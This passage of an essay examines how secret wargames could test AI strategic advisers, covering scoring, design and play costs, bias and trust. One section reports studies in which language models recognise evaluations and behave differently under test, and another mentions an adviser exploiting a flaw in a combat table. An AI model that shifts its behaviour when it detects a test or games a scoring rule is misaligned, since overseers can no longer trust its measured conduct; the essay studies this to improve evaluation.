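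Organisers can link old and new scores by having the same advisers play both games. Suppose three reference advisers average 62 points in Narrow Water and 54 in its replacement. The new game appears to be 8 points harder, so the organisers add 8 points to every score on it.

That correction is very uncertain, because one of the reference advisers may just suit Narrow Water. With the invented figures, the correction has a standard error of about 8.6 points. If the other seven games stay the same, the error in the overall average is only about 1 point. But these errors build up, and once the organisers have replaced all eight games, the link to the original scale will have a standard error of about 3 points. Using twelve reference advisers would halve that error.

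The reference advisers must not change between tests, so organisers should use models they can keep and run on their own computers. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models, and they warn that ratings become unreliable when too few comparisons connect old models with new ones. However, organisers may not be able to keep the most advanced commercial models, and a game that is harder for weaker advisers may not be harder for strong ones.

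More sophisticated methods need more data than wargames are likely to provide. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, used a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty from past results. With 200 questions, 38.5 per cent of the full test, they could predict a changing AI agent's full score to within about 1 percentage point on average, but they had 574 earlier runs to work from. An organiser with three advisers and a new game every year would do better to report which advisers beat which in that year's games, and to claim progress between years only when the change is much larger than the error in linking one year's scores to another's.

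## What do many independent games cost, and can they be made more cheaply?

In the worked example, organisers needed about 70 independent designs to detect a 5-point gap between two advisers, and would have to replace those designs as they wore out. Whether anyone can afford this depends on the cost of making a game, which organisers pay once per design, and the cost of playing it, which they pay for every run.

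### The price of a design

Staff at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) say that scoping, designing, testing and developing a wargame all come before anyone plays it for real. Published budgets rarely list this work separately from the play and analysis that follow.

GAO asked 42 organisations in the US Department of Defense what they had spent on wargames in the fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Thirty-five gave figures, totalling at least $279 million. GAO doesn't consider the total comprehensive or reliable, because the organisations don't have to track these costs. One Pentagon division runs games with its own salaried staff and doesn't record their hours or bill the sponsor. Better figures may not appear soon. GAO recommended that the armed services evaluate the costs and benefits of standard training and qualifications for wargamers, but not those of the games themselves.

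The department's Wargaming Incentive Fund provides a more useful figure. It has $10 million a year for games on senior leaders' priorities, and most awards are between $200,000 and $500,000. Overall, the fund spends 60 per cent of its money on contracts to design and run games, and the rest on costs such as travel. If a typical award splits the same way, designing and running a game costs $120,000 to $300,000, and the design alone costs less.

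CNA, the research organisation that includes the Center for Naval Analyses, has nearly 20 wargamers who design and run about 20 games a year (CNA 2024). Each game therefore takes about one person-year of work. If an experienced analyst costs an employer $200,000 to $300,000 a year with overheads, this matches the fund's awards fairly well.

Some games cost far more. Dstl's *ASTRID* (2022), a tasking form from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, includes a contractor's quote of £1.5 million for two years' work on CIRSIUM, a British Army wargame. The form calls the work development in one place and a programme in another, so the price may include some play. The army now seems to buy the two separately. Contracts Finder (2024), a government register, lists £1.02 million for CIRSIUM's development over the next two years, and another notice there lists £2.38 million for a wargame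 programme over the same period. Seventy designs at £1.5 million each would cost £105 million, before the cost of playing them.

The cheapest purchase is a wargaming platform for the UK Ministry of Defence, which BidStats' *Wargaming Platform Development* (2024) lists at £27,250. The notice classes it as software development, so the ministry may have bought less than a finished game.

Larger contracts are little help in estimating the cost of a single game, because they bundle many services together. Defense Mirror's *BAE Systems To Provide Wargame Support Services For US Marine Corps* reports a ceiling of $36.2 million over five years for research, planning, execution and assessment. Microwaves & RF's *Naval War College Assigns Netsimco War Game Contract* (2021) gives about $59 million over five years for a contract that also covers teaching, research and computers.

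Buildings and computers have long inflated wargaming budgets. *Wargaming Activities in the Department of Defense* (1989), an audit by the department's Inspector General, covered military colleges and training centres with a combined budget of about $60 million for 1987 and $510 million planned for the next five years. Many were buying computers, developing models and putting up buildings without clear objectives, and some duplicated each other's work. The auditors thought that closing or cutting back certain activities could save $62 million. Organisers of a secret test can share buildings and computers, but they need to duplicate some design work, because separate teams have to solve the same problems in different ways.

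### A studio that made 135 games

The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own studio to make puzzle games in bulk. A lead developer supervised production, other developers each made games, and an engineer built tools for them all. *ARC-AGI-3* describes four stages:

1. A developer writes a description of an idea, and the team reviews it before anyone builds anything.
2. The developer builds a prototype and colleagues play it.
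3. Members of the public play it, and it goes back to the developer if too few can finish.
4. The studio assigns the finished game to the public set or one of the private sets.

Each developer had three or four games in progress at different stages, so they could work on one while another waited for testers. Coming up with ideas was often harder than writing code, so better software may not make original games cheap.

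The Foundation publishes what it paid its testers, but not what it paid its developers. Each tester received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. The 486 testers tried 414 candidate games, of which 135 reached the final sets. If each person attended once, attendance fees totaled about $56,000 to $68,000, or about $400 to $500 for each game kept.

Wargames would take much longer to test than puzzle games. The median attempt at a puzzle game took 7.4 minutes, so ten attempts took little more than an hour of playing time. A single eight-hour trial of Narrow Water by two teams of five would take 80 person-hours. If wargame designs failed as often as the puzzle games did, producing 70 usable ones would take more than 200 candidates, though a team could reject many of those on paper.

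Organisers could borrow one of the studio's ways of saving money. Before people tested a game, the studio ran a program that made up to a million random moves in it, to find crashes and levels that a player could win by luck. A similar test of a digital combat table would probably expose the convoy trick in an afternoon, but the method can't find weaknesses in a panel of human umpires.

### The price of playing

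*Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, November 2026) describes Global 21, the largest game the US Naval War College has held. It had over 700 participants and ran 20 hours a day for nine days. The article doesn't give its cost. If every participant worked one eight-hour shift a day, this single run took about 50,000 person-hours, or some 28 working years.

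The organisers used simulation software to help work out which ships each side could find and track, and AI tools to help analyse the game. Both required extra staff, computing power and space. The simulation also required details that senior commanders don't normally decide, such as a ship's course and speed, so some players had to stay on watch during adjudication to set them.

Compton and colleagues warn that designers may fit the length of a turn to the time a simulation takes to run, and the players' orders to the format it accepts. A dozen secret games built around the same simulation could therefore end up with similar turn lengths and the same permitted moves, even if their designers had never met.

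A test of an adviser doesn't need to be as large as Global 21. Some of the Pentagon's games involve only a few people around a table for a few hours. The ARC testers earned about $77 to $93 an hour before bonuses, and at those rates two teams of five would cost about $7,000 for a day. Umpires, rooms and travel would be extra, and experienced officials would cost more than members of the public.

Wargames would be cheaper to run if AI models played every role. Testing one leading model on ARC-AGI-3 costs tens of thousands of dollars. If that covers the 55 semi-private games, each game costs at least several hundred dollars, even though the ARC Prize Foundation cuts off a model that uses five times as many moves as the median person. A wargame played entirely by models might cost a similar amount. But it would show how AI players respond to advice, not how the adviser's human clients would.

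### How many runs should each design get?

Organisers with a fixed budget must split it between replaying existing games and paying for new ones. The best split depends on what each costs and on how scores vary.

Let c_d be the cost of a design and c_r the cost of playing it once with each adviser under comparison. A test with D designs and R runs of each costs

D × (c_d + R·c_r).

For a given precision, the number of designs needed is proportional to s_ad² + s_r²/R, where s_ad is the standard deviation of the adviser-by-design interaction and s_r that of run noise. The total cost is therefore proportional to

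(c_d + R·c_r) × (s_ad² + s_r²/R).

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and only two of them depend on R. One is R·c_r·s_ad², which grows with every extra run. The other is c_d·s_r²/R, which shrinks. Their product is the same whatever R is, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, and that happens at

R = √[(c_d/c_r) × (s_r²/s_ad²)].

The earlier worked example used standard deviations of 10 points for the interaction and 15 for run noise. With invented costs of $200,000 for a design and $200 for a run with each adviser, R, the number of runs per design, is √(1,000 × 2.25), or about 47. Detecting a 5-point gap then requires about 66 designs and costs about $13.8 million. The table repeats the calculation for other prices.

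| Cost of a design | Cost of one run with each of two advisers | Best number of runs | Designs for a 5-point gap | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $200 | 47 | 66 | $13.8 million |
| $200,000 | $14,000 | 6 | 87 | $24.7 million |
| $200,000 | $20,000 | 5 | 91 | $27.3 million |
| $35,000 | $14,000 | 2 | 134 | $8.4 million |

The second row is closest to the published prices. Its design cost is the low end of the Incentive Fund's awards and may be somewhat too high, because those awards also pay for play. Its running cost is $7,000 for each adviser. The last row uses a rough conversion of the British platform's price and optimistically assumes that this amount would buy a complete and independent game.

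Organisers don't need to find R exactly. In the first row, either 20 or 100 runs per design would cost about $14.3 million in total, only 4 per cent above the minimum. The size of the interaction affects the cost far more. If it were 5 points instead of 10, organisers would need only about 18 designs, at a total cost of around $3.9 million. A pilot with six designs would cost $1.2 million plus the runs, and could prevent organisers from commissioning dozens of unnecessary games.

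They could also settle for less precision. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 17 designs in the first row and costs $3.6 million. That might be enough to rule out a bad adviser, though not to choose between two good ones.

The cost per adviser falls when more advisers play the same games. At the second row's prices, testing ten advisers would take about 110 designs with three runs each. The total would rise to $45 million, but the cost per adviser would fall from over $12 million to $4.5 million. Companies could reasonably pay part of this, as long as paying gave them no access to the games.

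Qualified people may be harder to find than money. At their current rate, CNA's wargamers would need more than three years to make 66 games, even if they worked for no other clients. The Naval War College told GAO that it could meet only about 40 per cent of the demand for its games, and eight of the eleven US combatant commands said they lacked the resources for theirs. Elizabeth Bartels, in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016), wrote that designers, qualified players and technical experts are all in limited supply. A ministry that doubled its budget might therefore hire the same designers for twice as many games, and all the games would reflect those designers' habits.

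### New numbers in an old design

The cheapest way to make another game is to change the numbers in an existing one. Narrow Water's organisers could give Orrin more patrol boats, halve Sella's fuel reserves or rewrite the combat table.

CNA has built a family of games this way. In 2000 it helped develop SCUDHunt for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Players manage sensors and search a map for hidden missile launchers. SCUDHunt became the basis for many other games and evolved into SubHunt and CarrierHunt. Judging by their names, those two also involve searching for something hidden, so an adviser that knew how to divide a search area among sensors would probably do well in all three.

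The formula for clustered designs shows when such variations stop being worth the money. Suppose each costs $20,000, and an adviser's interactions with any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. Two versions then count as 1.33 independent designs, three as 1.5 and four as 1.6. The second version adds a third of a design for $20,000, which works out at $60,000 per design, compared with $200,000 for a wholly new one. The fourth adds only a tenth, so it is no better value than a new design, and the fifth is worse. Even a thousand versions would count as fewer than two designs. The organisers can spread the same number of runs over all the versions, so the cost of playing doesn't change.

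Some changes are worth more than others because they alter the best strategy. Doubling the number of patrol boats makes Narrow Water harder but may leave large convoys as the best strategy. Rewriting the combat table so that escorts get in each other's way would make large convoys fail, and it would cost no more.

### Seminar and matrix games

In a seminar game, the players talk through a crisis and the organisers decide what happens next. In a matrix game, a player proposes an action, states the intended result and gives reasons why it should work. Other players give reasons why it shouldn't, and an umpire or a dice roll decides the outcome. Neither game needs a combat table or special software, so a small team could probably write one in weeks.

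Both suit cabinet-level decisions better than a game about ship movements would. But ten matrix games about ten different crises all use the same procedure, so they are closer to ten scenarios under one design than to ten independent games. An adviser that always supplies three plausible reasons will have an advantage in all ten. That advantage won't help against a real opponent who doesn't care how well Sella's cabinet argues.

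Organisers can recover some independence by varying how they decide the games' results. In one game, the umpires might vote in secret. In another, the designers might write down beforehand how Orrin's government will react to certain moves, whatever the players say about them. Even so, a set of only discussion games would give persuasiveness too much weight, so organisers would do better to mix a few discussion games with other kinds of game.

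### Games written by language models

In November 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tried out language models as umpires, players, assistants and scenario writers. According to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), a model playing the whole game by itself kept the story coherent but made critical mistakes in procedure. With human players, it explained the rules well but applied them less well. Its performance improved significantly once the staff gave it the rules in a structured format.

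Models could therefore save designers a lot of drafting, as long as somebody checks the result. But games written to fit one structured format may turn out alike, just as games built around one simulation can. The ARC studio's experience suggests that drafting may also be the easier part of the work. A model can produce 500 ideas for blockade games in an hour, but nobody knows how many would differ in ways that matter to a player.

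The more serious risk is that a model will write its own assumptions into the games, such as that a measured response calms a crisis, and that an adviser built on the same model will share them. Organisers could check for this by having models from two companies write ten games each, then testing an adviser built on each model in all 20. If each adviser did better in the games written by its own model, shared assumptions would be the likely explanation. The comparison would miss any assumption common to both models, so it should also include some games written by people.

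It would be safer to have people decide what makes a strategy succeed and leave the model to write the briefings, maps and forms, but this would save less money. The designers should also run the model on their own computers, so that the model's provider can't see the game.

### Hobby designers

Hobby designers make playable games on small budgets, and they far outnumber professionals. Some share the professionals' habits, but organisers could look for people who design unusual games about trade, elections or family quarrels.

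The retail price of a game is a poor guide to what designers would charge for a secret one. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the public could buy Hedgemony, a strategy game from the research organisation RAND, for $250. Buyers of a published game share the cost of designing it, but a secret game has only one customer to cover that cost. The designer would also want payment for giving up royalties and public credit for years.

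Because good ideas are scarce, organisers could buy short proposals before paying for full games. Two hundred one-page proposals at $500 each would cost $100,000, half the assumed price of a single design. A review panel could reject proposals that resembled each other, then pay for the best 20 to be developed into games, pairing each author with an experienced wargamer. The rejected authors would know only their own ideas, so they would have little to leak.

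Hobby designers often try out games on friends, but a secret game would need testers who had agreed not to discuss it. A designer working alone may also lack specialist knowledge. For example, a mistake about how insurers behave in a blockade might lead the game to reward bad advice, so the organisers would still have to pay for expert review.

### Sharing the cost among allies

If eleven countries each made six games, together they would have the 66 designs in the table's first row, at a cost of about $1.3 million per country. Allies already play wargames together. For example, the US Navy's 2022 logistics game included players from Australia and Japan.

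Sixty-six games from eleven countries might not amount to 66 independent games, though. If one team wrote each country's six games and their interactions had a correlation of 0.3, the effective number would be about 26, enough to detect a gap of 8 points but not 5. Each country would need several teams that worked separately. NATO members also train their officers in shared doctrine, so there is reason to include countries outside the alliance.

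Pooling can easily turn into standardisation. In *Wargaming for Improved Acquisition*, Reese (2026) argues that the Pentagon needs many separate games about military purchasing instead of one large series. To make the results comparable, he wants common scenarios and designs that other organisations can see. Reese directs wargaming at a contractor and declares a commercial interest. His concern about comparability is reasonable for games meant to inform budgets, but common scenarios would defeat the purpose of a secret test. Allies can compare advisers without common scenarios if every adviser plays every game and each country reports its scores on the same scale.

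Countries could therefore keep their rulebooks at home, run the tests themselves and exchange only the scores. Nobody could then check another country's umpires until that country retired the game. A government whose companies sell advisers would also have a reason to write games that suit those advisers. The simplest safeguard is to rank those advisers only by their scores in other countries' games.

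## What can a good score on secret games not show?

An adviser can overfit to a single game, as the one in Narrow Water did to the combat table. It can also overfit to wargames in general, by picking up habits that work in nearly every game but not in a real crisis. Keeping designs secret and varied guards against overfitting to a single game, but not to wargames in general, because the secret games have the same basic features as all the others.

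### Features that most wargames share

Most wargames are played in turns. Orrin's patrol boats wait while Sella's cabinet talks, and the cabinet then gets a clear report of what happened. In a real blockade, reports arrive late and contradict each other, and the other side can act at any moment. An adviser that needs clear reports could do well in any number of games and still give bad advice in a real blockade.

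Games also give human players a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality, according to League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). People who have travelled to spend two days in a crisis want to act, and designers usually write crises in which they can. An adviser that recommends a convoy will seem more useful than one that recommends waiting a week, even if the incident would have passed by itself.

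Umpires have to rule even when nobody knows what would happen. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that common ways of adjudicating become unreliable for new problems with little data, such as a regional nuclear conflict, partly because designers treat umpires as impartial controllers when they are dominant players. If he is right, an adviser gains in almost every game by writing plans that umpires find easy to believe.

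Games also usually end within days. A neighbour that rearms because of Sella's victory might take five years to do it, and the score won't include the resulting harm to Sella.

Games in English also can't show how an adviser would treat a cabinet that consults it in another language. League and Dawson cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that models give more regime-friendly answers when prompted in the language of a country with tight control of the press, though that research wasn't about strategy.

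### Why more games don't remove the error

Suppose we could score an adviser's help in real crises on the same 100-point scale as its help in games. Let b be the shared bias, which is how many points better the adviser does in wargames generally than in real crises. Setting aside differences in difficulty, the error in its average score is b + e, where e is the error from the adviser-by-design interaction and run noise. Squaring this gives b² + 2be + e². Since e averages zero, the middle term does too, and the expected squared error over D designs is

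b² + (s_ad² + s_r²/R)/D.

Adding designs shrinks the second term but does not change b². The table uses the standard deviations from the earlier worked example (10 points for the interaction and 15 for run noise), 20 runs per design, and an invented shared bias of 6 points.

| Designs | Shared bias squared | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 22.3 | 7.6 points |
| 20 | 36 | 5.6 | 6.4 points |
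| 100 | 36 | 1.1 | 6.1 points |

A bias that raised every adviser's score equally wouldn't affect the ranking. But suppose it raises only Alder's score, by 6 points, and Birch would be 3 points better in a real crisis. Alder would then lead by 3 points on average in the games. The chance that Alder scores higher, and the ministry buys the wrong adviser, is 67 per cent with five game designs, 82 per cent with 20 and 98 per cent with 100.

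League and Dawson compare this problem to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Using many game designs helps if only some of them bias the score. If they all do, evaluators need a test case whose correct result they already know.

There is no known standard for calibrating tests of strategic advice. League and Dawson call calibration the great challenge, since nobody has fought a nuclear war that could supply the data. They suggest comparing AI decisions with calculated solutions from game theory, historical cases and human play, but accept that none of these fully solves the problem.

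Organisers can still remove part of the bias by varying what their games have in common. In half of the games, the provocation could turn out to be a mistake that a patient cabinet would discover by waiting. A tendency to favour action would then help in some games and hurt in others. Its effect would become part of the interaction, which does average out over extra designs. A guide to wargame failures from CNA divides a game into elements such as rules, participants, analysis and audience, and examines each as a possible source of trouble. Organisers could use it as a checklist to find which elements are identical in all their games. Some will stay identical whatever organisers do, because everyone involved always knows that no lives are at risk.

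### Passing an examination and failing in a game

The US Army War College has evidence that language models can show a good knowledge of strategy and still give poor advice. All four systems passed its oral examination, but Boyce and colleagues say it doesn't reproduce the judgement an officer needs. On judgement, they point to a companion article, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, which describes two exercises from July 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o.

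Early in a game about the Pacific, a team of officers on a staff course asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The other was the exercise in which the AI system didn't mention Taiwan. Trainee strategists drafting a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack left it out too. They didn't simply copy the system, since their final proposal was far less aggressive than its first recommendation.

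Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI, by its nature, can't reason about situations without precedent. Their evidence, which they themselves call "anecdotal and experiential", is much too weak to support that conclusion. The students also missed Taiwan, which doesn't show that people are incapable of thinking of it. GPT-4o was also older than the models that sat the examination in 2026, so some of the contrast may just reflect progress. A fair comparison would give the same model both tests.

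The Taiwan episode exposes a weakness in secret games. A facilitator noticed the omission in that case, but if the designers of a dozen blockade games all forget that Sella's neighbours might close their ports, an adviser that also forgets this can get full marks in every game.

A short game also shows little about what happens after months of use, because the team may have started using its adviser only that morning. Wilcox and Metcalf open with a fictional officer whose AI system has been right for a week and now gives her 60 seconds to authorise lethal fire. They worry that officers who routinely leave their thinking to such systems will lose the skill to check them.

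### Do games with AI players say anything about war?

Some wargamers think that replacing human players with language models to save money would make the games pointless. Panda and Reddie call games played only by AI models a category error. In their view, a wargame is a way to study how people think under pressure, and running one between models wrongly treats it as a search for the best move. Such games provide data on language models but very little on how humans would conduct a nuclear crisis.

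Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever play a matrix game as an expert does. She argues that people have grudges and favourites, forget things, and care about surviving, while a model tries to produce the best output for a set goal.

League and Dawson agree that games between models are better evidence about the models than about how humans would fight. But they expect future decisions to come from teams of people and AI systems, and want wargaming to study any decision-maker, human or not. Organisers testing an AI adviser want data on a language model, so Panda and Reddie's objection doesn't rule out the test.

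The objection is much stronger against using models as Sella's ministers or Orrin's commanders. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They suspect that the model was repeating history instead of reasoning. An adviser that predicted the invasion would score well against that opponent, but it might also be repeating history.

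Cohen's "ever" is an untested prediction. Organisers could test part of it by giving the same advice to human and AI teams in the same game. If AI ministers accepted most of the advice and human ministers ignored most of it, the AI teams' results would be of little use to a client.

She also says that good designers care more about the process of a game than about how it ends, and I find this point harder to answer. Panda and Reddie likewise place much of a game's value in how and why players decide. A score leaves most of that out. Sella's cabinet may get its fuel because the advice was good, or because the ministers spent an hour working out what was wrong with it. Organisers should therefore interview the players afterwards and give the client their accounts along with the score.

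### When the adviser recognises a test

An adviser may recognise a secret game as a test even if it has never seen the game before. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were from tests. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like 89 per cent of the time. The lowest scorers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, would do so 76 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

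Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. However, *EvalDetectBench* measures only whether models can spot a test when asked, and a model that spots one may not change its behavior.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved in similar real work. All six behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

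The likely reason is that the models guessed wrongly about the purpose of the test, which was to measure whether they respected warnings. According to Infobae, they succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they guessed this purpose, and in 22.8 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them a correct or incorrect purpose changed the results greatly, in opposite directions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, but the experiment with stated purposes doesn't depend on that match.

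In a newer study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may still fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation.

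Anthropic's own figures, reported by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, also support this. Reviewers examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits, and a judge model linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much those choices changed, or in which direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside company that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

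Nobody seems to have measured any of this for wargame advice, but hiding the test would be difficult. A briefing about invented countries such as Orrin and Sella is obviously fiction. An adviser might decide that the organisers are checking for recklessness and recommend patience throughout, then advise a real cabinet more boldly. Or it might take more risks in the game because no real ship can sink. Real country names would make the game less obvious, but *How we measure alignment*, a post by OpenAI, reports that newer models also notice inconsistent details and obstacles that seem planted.

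Organisers can find out how much the adviser's guess about what the game is for affects the score. They could tell some teams' advisers that it tests restraint, tell others that it tests resolve, and leave the rest to guess. If the advice stays much the same, the score probably doesn't depend on the guess. If the advice changes a lot, a high score may only mean that the adviser guessed well. The test could still rank advisers usefully, since OpenAI found that models with better scores on its warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

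### Can anyone trust a test they may not see?

A company whose adviser fails a secret game has good reason to question the game's quality. The organisers may have made a mistake, as happened with FrontierMath's unpublished problems, or favoured a competitor. If outsiders cannot inspect the game, the company has only the organisers' word that it was sound and fair.

The organisers could let a few outside reviewers with no stake in any adviser read the rulebooks and watch some runs in confidence. The reviewers would then publish a judgement without describing the games. Each company under test could strike names from a list of candidates. Two or three reviewers are probably enough, because each one might leak the game.

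The organisers should also fix the adjudication rules before play begins, including Orrin's reactions to the most likely moves. Otherwise an umpire who wants a certain adviser to do well could decide in week four that Orrin's government was about to give in. The organisers can also keep the umpires from learning which teams have an adviser.

Outsiders still need to know that nobody rewrote those rules afterwards. A cryptographic commitment can prove this without revealing the rules. Before the test, the organiser puts the rulebook, the adjudication rules and the scoring formula in one file and adds a long random string. She then runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256 and publishes the result, a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single comma would give a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. When she later publishes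 the file, anyone can hash it and check that the fingerprints match. Until then, the random string prevents people from guessing the contents and hashing their guesses to see if they are right.

A matching fingerprint proves only that the rulebook file hasn't changed, and the rules could still be bad. An organiser could also run 20 games and report only the 12 with convenient results. To rule this out, she should publish the fingerprints of all 20 games at the start, along with how many times she plans to run each.

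If the organisers publish games when they retire them, they should use a public lottery to choose which ones to retire early, so that they can't hold back the embarrassing ones. Suppose three of 12 games have serious faults that outsiders would recognise. If the organisers retire two games each year by lot, the chance of exposing at least one faulty game is 45 per cent by the end of the first year and 75 per cent by the end of the second. That is a reasonable deterrent against cheating, but a ministry may have bought the wrong adviser before a faulty game is exposed.

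### What a low score can show

A low score can be more informative than a high one. In most respects a game is easier than a crisis, because the briefing is truthful, the rules are written down and the clock stops while people think. An adviser that can't cope with a game is unlikely to cope with a real crisis.

Suppose half of the advisers on the market are sound. Suppose also that sound advisers pass a set of secret games 90 per cent of the time, and that unsound ones pass 60 per cent of the time because they have learned what wargames reward. A pass then raises the chance that an adviser is sound from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 20 per cent.

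A failing score is useful evidence only if sound advisers rarely fail. If the games penalise patience and a sound adviser passes only 65 per cent of the time, an adviser that fails has a 47 per cent chance of being sound, so the result is almost useless. The adviser may also have failed because it misjudged the purpose of the test, like the OpenAI models that did worse in testing than at work. Organisers can check for this by stating the purpose and running the game again.

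They should then look at how the adviser failed. A low score for caution may reflect the umpires more than the advice. But Donovan's disregard for the team's resources would have been a fault in a real headquarters too. If an adviser keeps assigning escorts that Sella doesn't have, although the briefing lists the whole fleet, a ministry can reject that adviser without deciding how closely the games resemble a war.
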